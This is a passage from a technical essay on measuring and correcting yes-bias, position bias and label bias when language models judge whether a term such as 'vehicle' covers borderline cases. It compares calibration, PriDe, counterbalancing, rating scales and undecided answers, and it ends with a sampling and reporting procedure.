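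The table shows the share of the original average bias that remained and the relative change in accuracy. A negative share means the bias reversed direction. The shares are calculated from the changes that Bhatt and Ivanova report.

| Questions and prompt | Generic: bias left | Generic: accuracy | Specific: bias left | Specific: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, question only | −51% | −13.1% | −2% | +1.4% |
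| Concepts, with examples | +44% | +2.1% | +7% | +7.2% |
| With context, question only | −36% | −6.1% | +9% | +2.1% |
| With context, with examples | −108% | −0.9% | −6% | +5.3% |

The Generic correction overshot in three of the four conditions and undershot in the other. In the worst case, it replaced the bias with one of about the same size in the opposite direction. This may be because how often a text opens with "Yes" has little to do with how a model answers questions about whether a term covers a case. The Specific correction left little bias in any condition and raised average accuracy in all four, although accuracy fell for the MPT models in one of them.

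Zhou and colleagues' own, closely related method subtracts each answer's average score over a batch of unlabeled questions. About ten questions were enough for good results. Over 13 tasks, the method raised the smaller PaLM 2 model's average accuracy from 66 to 74 percent, while calibration with "N/A" lowered it to 62 percent.

### When most of the cases belong

Subtracting an average makes sense only if we know what the average should be. Bhatt and Ivanova's sets were balanced, so an unbiased model's scores should have been roughly balanced too. For an unfamiliar term, we don't know how many cases belong, and that is usually what we want to find out.

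Suppose that 80 of 100 cases belong to a term, and that an unbiased model judges all 100 correctly. Let x be the log-odds of "yes", log p(yes) − log p(no), which is the same x as in the S-shaped curve used earlier. The average of x over these cases is (60 × 4 + 20 × 1 − 20 × 4)/100 = 1.8, so c is 0.9. Subtracting c from "yes" and adding it to "no" lowers every x by 1.8:

| Cases | Number | x before | x after | Answer after |
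|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear members | 60 | +4 | +2.2 | Yes |
| Less clear members | 20 | +1 | −0.8 | No |
| Non-members | 20 | −4 | −5.8 | No |

The correction has wrongly excluded 20 true members and lowered the model's accuracy from 100 to 80 percent. If only 20 of the 100 cases belonged, the same procedure could wrongly include non-members. It would also make a broad draft and a narrow draft of a specification look more alike, because it shifts the average score for each to zero.

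Zhou and colleagues let users adjust the strength of their correction with labeled examples, which raised average accuracy by another percentage point. But we ask models about borderline cases because we don't have reliable labels for them.

The same problem arises when models compare the quality of two items. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that these comparisons alone can't separate true quality from the judge's bias, so the split between the two depends on a prior assumption. A paired design, which presents the same items in different versions, solves the problem.

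For a membership question, the natural pair is the question and its opposite. If x is the log-odds of "yes" without bias and w is the pull toward "yes", the log-odds of "yes" are x + w for "Does the term cover it?" and −x + w for "Does it fall outside the term?" The average over both questions is w, however many cases belong. In the example above, the average would be 0, so the correction would leave every case unchanged. Averaging over both questions makes the Specific correction much safer, but it needs two model calls for each case in the sample and relies on the questions being true opposites.

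Subtraction may not balance the answers, even on a balanced set. *TriCalRAG* (2026) tested two models on computer logs, half of which contained anomalies. It flagged each combination of model, dataset and prompt in which the model labeled more than 85 percent or fewer than 15 percent of the logs as anomalous. Of 24 combinations, it flagged 11 without correction, 10 with calibration on an empty input and 12 with batch calibration. This may be because a few extreme scores can shift the average a lot without changing many answers.

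Adding the three most similar labeled incidents to the prompt worked much better, and none of the eight combinations was lopsided. A specification could also include decided cases. But telling a model that a moped is a vehicle gives it new information about the rule, so any change in its answer about scooters may come from a different reading of the rule as well as from less bias.

### Clear cases as anchors

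We can also avoid the balance problem by measuring the bias on cases with undisputed answers, such as cars and bananas, and applying the result to the scooter. If we choose equal numbers of members and non-members, the average should be zero without bias.

Clear cases are a poor measure of the bias on borderline ones because bias barely changes their answers, as with the car and the scooter earlier. Suppose that clear members have x = 4, clear non-members have x = −4, and the form of the question adds 0.5 to both. The model answers "yes" to 98.9 percent of the members and 2.9 percent of the non-members, so the bias score is 0.989 + 0.029 − 1, or about 0.02. For a case at an exact tie, the same shift gives "yes" 62 percent of the time under either question, so the bias score is 0.24, about 13 times the score for the clear cases. If we record only the most likely answers, the bias score for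 the clear cases is zero.

If we have the probabilities, we can avoid part of this error by working in log-odds. In the example, the clear cases then have scores of 4.5 and −3.5, which average 0.5. In practice, we can't do this with sampled answers, because a model that outputs "yes" in all 100 samples could have log-odds of 5 or 15.

Working in log-odds also doesn't help if the shift is larger on borderline cases, and some evidence suggests it is. Labruna and colleagues found that position bias changed in both size and direction as questions became more uncertain. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models resisted position bias much better on factual questions than when choosing the response people preferred.

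Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, studied a different source of bias, the model's own earlier answers in the same conversation. Twelve models judged computer code, forum comments and meals after a series of exchanges in which most answers had been "yes" or most had been "no". The earlier answers shifted the new ones in the same direction, with a standardized effect of 0.36 on items where the model had been uncertain and 0.15 on the rest. The difference could come from a constant shift that shows up more when "yes" and "no" are nearly tied, or from a shift that grows with uncertainty. Either way, testing only clear cases would have underestimated the effect.

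Clear cases are still useful for checking whether a model understands the reversed question. If it answers that a car falls outside the term "vehicle", it has probably misunderstood the question, and its answers to the same question about scooters are unreliable.

### Estimating a prior for the labels

PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, corrects for position and label bias when the model answers with a letter. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two things, the model's prior preference for that letter and its belief in the option next to it:

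P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option)

To estimate the prior, we ask the model about a small sample of cases, changing the order of the options but keeping the letters in place. For each case, we average the log-probability of each letter over the orders and rescale the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Because every option appears next to every letter, the effect of the options' content cancels out. We average the resulting priors over the sample. For each remaining case, we ask once and divide the probability of each letter by its prior.

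In the scooter example from the earlier table, the model chose A with probability 0.71 when A meant "covered" and 0.62 when A meant "not covered". The log-odds of A were 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7, so the prior for A is 67 percent. Subtracting 0.7 from 0.9 leaves 0.2, or a 55 percent probability of "covered", which is the value set for the case itself in the example.

PriDe doesn't depend on how many cases the term covers, because the effect of the content cancels out within each case. It also needs few extra calls. With n options, rotating through the orders takes n calls per case and trying every order takes n! calls, but Zheng and colleagues got good results by estimating the prior from only 5 percent of the questions. For 1,000 two-option questions, that means 1,050 calls instead of 2,000. If a service doesn't release probabilities, each call has to be replaced by many. For GPT-3.5,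 Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers as a substitute for the probabilities.

The main limitation is that one prior has to fit every case. Zheng and colleagues found that priors transferred reasonably well between subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different, and they recommend re-estimating the prior when the subject changes. They also found that PriDe mostly changed answers the model had little confidence in. On membership questions, those would be the borderline cases, so an inaccurate prior would cause the most errors there. It therefore seems better to estimate the prior on borderline cases than on clear ones.

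PriDe also doesn't remove any bias toward a particular verdict, because changing the order of "It is covered" and "It is not covered" doesn't change which of them is affirmative.

### The cost of full counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means asking about every case in every form of the question instead of estimating a correction from a sample. Brucks and Toubia, for example, used 32 versions. Combining both polarities of the question with both orders of "yes" and "no" gives four forms, and Huang's design with letters has eight. The table gives the number of calls needed for 50 cases when one call per question returns the probabilities.

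| Method | Calls for 50 cases |
|---|---|
| One question, no correction | 50 |
| Specific correction | 50 |
| Calibration on three empty inputs | 53 |
| PriDe, with the prior from 10 cases | 60 |
| Polarity × order | 200 |
| Polarity × letters × order | 400 |
| Brucks and Toubia's 32 versions | 1,600 |

Without probabilities, we have to multiply these figures by the number of samples. Ten samples of eight forms would take 4,000 calls.

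Reversing only the order of the options and their labels does not remove yes-bias or verdict attachment. Reversing the question's polarity cancels both in z, the estimate of the model's reading, as long as the two questions are opposites. That condition matters in practice because Huang found different biases with differently worded opposites.

Strong biases can also hide a weak preference. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) warns that averaging over option orders works only if the model is sufficiently sure of its choice. Suppose the model's log-odds for "covered" would be 0.2 without bias, and putting an option first adds 3 to its log-odds. The model then answers "covered" 96 percent of the time when that option comes first and 6 percent when it comes second. The average is 51 percent, compared with 55 percent without the bias. Recording only the most likely answer in each order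 gives exactly 50 percent. Averaging the log-odds, 3.2 and −2.8, gives the correct 0.2, so it's better to average log-odds when they are available.

Some instability may remain after averaging. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes another team's test with 20 options, which combined a label prior with an average over all 20 rotations of the list. The rate of flipped answers fell from 33 percent to between 14 and 18 percent.

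Counterbalancing can't remove a bias that is the same in every version of a question. If we ask about 50 cases in one conversation, the earlier answers can influence every version of the later questions. In Temkit's experiments, five earlier exchanges had as much effect as fifty, and even an equal mix of "yes" and "no" shifted the models toward "no". Starting a new conversation for each question avoids this influence.

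### Asking for a rating

A rating scale avoids the words "yes" and "no" and lets the model express a moderate view. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang compared ratings with binary answers in five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The models played survey respondents with assigned profiles and judged 210 statements, such as the claim that abortion should be legal. They either rated their support from 0 to 10 or chose between support and opposition. Ratings above the midpoint counted as support.

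The models supported 74.5 percent of the statements when they gave ratings, but only 60.7 percent when "yes" meant support. Replacing the words with digits didn't remove the difference. Support was 65.7 percent when 1 meant support and 58.7 percent when 0 did.

In a second experiment, the models judged whether 213 news headlines were positive:

| Answer format | Judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
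| K or L, with balanced meanings | 24.6% |
| "Yes" means positive | 23.2% |
| "No" means positive | 59.3% |

The second row shows how strong the lean toward negative judgments was, and the last row shows the separate preference for the word "no".

These results don't prove that the ratings were correct. Treating the midpoint as the boundary assumes that a model with no preference would choose it, and a habit of giving generous ratings would produce the same gap. Lu, Zhang and Wang compared the headline ratings with human ones and found no significant overall bias, but the uncertainty was large enough to allow a substantial bias in either direction. The binary judgments were significantly more negative than people's.

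A rating may measure how typical a case is rather than whether the term covers it. If a model rated a penguin 6 out of 10 as a bird, a cutoff of 7 would exclude it, even though a penguin is clearly a bird. The question should ask how clearly the term covers the case, and the answers are worth checking on cases that are clear members but atypical.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* that the choice of scale substantially changed how well models agreed with people, and that overall agreement was best on a scale from 0 to 5. For "vehicle", Engel and McAdams got their closest match to people with seven verbal options. Neither result shows which scale would work best for "landscaping", so a rating is more useful as a second measurement than as a replacement for the balanced questions.

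### Free text and the undecided answer

Free text with later classification worked well for Huang's moral dilemmas, but membership questions will probably produce more replies that leave the matter open.

Classifying the models' replies as "yes" or "no" can also introduce a bias. Temkit first used a program that recognized "no" more readily than "yes." Correcting the program increased the measured effect of earlier answers from 0.14 to 0.17. The corrected program still couldn't classify 7 percent of the replies, and under the least favorable assumption about them, the effect would nearly vanish. The results should therefore include the share of unclassified replies.

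The model needs to be able to answer that the term doesn't settle the case, whether it writes freely or chooses from a list. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices can't reveal how often a judge considers a comparison tied. The same argument applies to judging whether a term covers a case. If a model forced to choose answers "covered" 60 percent of the time, it may never consider the case open, or it may consider it open 90 percent of the time, covered 6 percent and outside 4 percent, and split its undecided answers 60–40. More samples wouldn't distinguish these two possibilities.

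Counterbalancing doesn't solve this. Let c, o and g again be the probabilities that the model takes the case to be covered, outside or neither. A flip pair gives z = c + (c + g) − 1 = c − o, so an open case and an evenly disputed one both have z = 0.

But models don't always make good use of a third answer. In *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, most of the competitive models rarely chose "I don't know". *SATA-BENCH* (2025) found that "none of the above" worked somewhat better than "I don't know" in a method for selecting several correct options, though it tested only three fairly small models this way. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a neutral answer to tests of social bias rarely changed models' preferences by more than 5 percentage points. In its comparisons between two options, the neutral answer always came last, so position may have affected how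 often the models chose it.

The undecided answer can have biases of its own. *Neither True nor False* (2026) gave models sentences like "The patients improved" about groups in which only some had. The models answered "neither" for 40 percent of the positive sentences and only 8 percent of the negated ones. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that the order of the options affected whether a model answered or abstained. So we have to reverse the question and rotate the undecided answer along with the others.

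The wording also matters, because "I don't know" describes the model's knowledge, while "the specification leaves this open" is a claim about the text.

Undecided answers are best kept separate in the analysis. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) let judges give scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, and GPT-5.4 gave 0.5 in 28 percent of cases. Converting every 0.5 into a 0 or 1 produced a ranking of the judges that had almost no correlation with the original one. This was partly an artifact, since the conversion always counted the 0.5 as correct, but it shows how much a rule for converting undecided answers can affect the results.

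### A procedure for one term and 50 cases

The following procedure is suitable when a model's probabilities aren't available. Its numbers are a compromise between cost and precision, and nobody has tested this exact combination.

First, write one description of each case and use it throughout. Include the passage of the specification that contains the term. Then write two questions:

- "Does the term 'vehicle' in this rule cover an electric scooter?"
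- "Does an electric scooter fall outside the term 'vehicle' in this rule?"

A test can offer the model three answers without letters or numbers: "Yes", "No" and "The specification leaves this open". Three answers have six possible orders, so the two questions give 12 forms. Asking each form five times, in a new conversation each time, gives 60 replies per case and 3,000 for the term's 50 cases. Huang found that repeated answers to the same form varied much less than answers to different forms, so five samples from each of 12 forms should be more informative than 60 from one form.

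If the 50 cases don't include clear ones, the test should also include five obvious members and five obvious non-members, which takes another 600 calls. These ten cases are only for checking that the model handles both questions correctly. If it often gets the reversed question wrong, that question should be rewritten and the test restarted.

The next step is to convert each reply into a verdict. "Yes" to the first question and "no" to the second both mean "covered". A case counts as "covered", "outside" or "open" only if that is the most common verdict under each question separately. If the most common verdict changes with the question, the case is recorded as one where the model has no stable reading.

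The table shows three invented results, with 30 replies to each question. The bias b is the share of "yes" minus the share of "no" over all 60 replies.

| Case | "Cover?" yes / no / open | "Outside?" yes / no / open | Covered | Outside | Open | b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric scooter | 20 / 4 / 6 | 6 / 16 / 8 | 60% | 17% | 23% | +0.10 | Covered |
| Drone | 27 / 2 / 1 | 17 / 9 / 4 | 60% | 32% | 8% | +0.55 | No stable reading |
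| Toy car | 3 / 6 / 21 | 5 / 4 / 21 | 12% | 18% | 70% | −0.03 | Open |

The scooter and the drone both have 60 percent "covered" verdicts, but the model judges the scooter covered under both questions and reverses its verdict on the drone between them. Each verdict therefore needs the three percentages and b beside it. With 30 replies per question, a percentage has a standard error of up to 9 points, so a narrow lead requires more samples.

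For cases with no stable reading, researchers can try another opposite, such as "Is a drone something other than a vehicle under this rule?" They can then ask for a free-text answer and have a second model classify it as covered, outside or open. If the new opposite removes the contradiction, the original wording was probably at fault. It is better to report these results separately than to replace the original ones with them.

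For the whole set of 50 cases, report:

- how many cases are covered, outside, open or without a stable reading
- how many cases would count as covered under each question alone
- the average b and the share of cases whose verdict changed with the question
- how often the model chose the first answer printed, which should be about a third of the time
- the share of replies that fit none of the three answers
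- the full prompts, the model version, the dates, and how much the model actually reasoned

The margin of error for the average b should be calculated by resampling the 50 cases, not the 3,000 replies. The replies about one case all depend on the same description and the same reading, so treating them as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.
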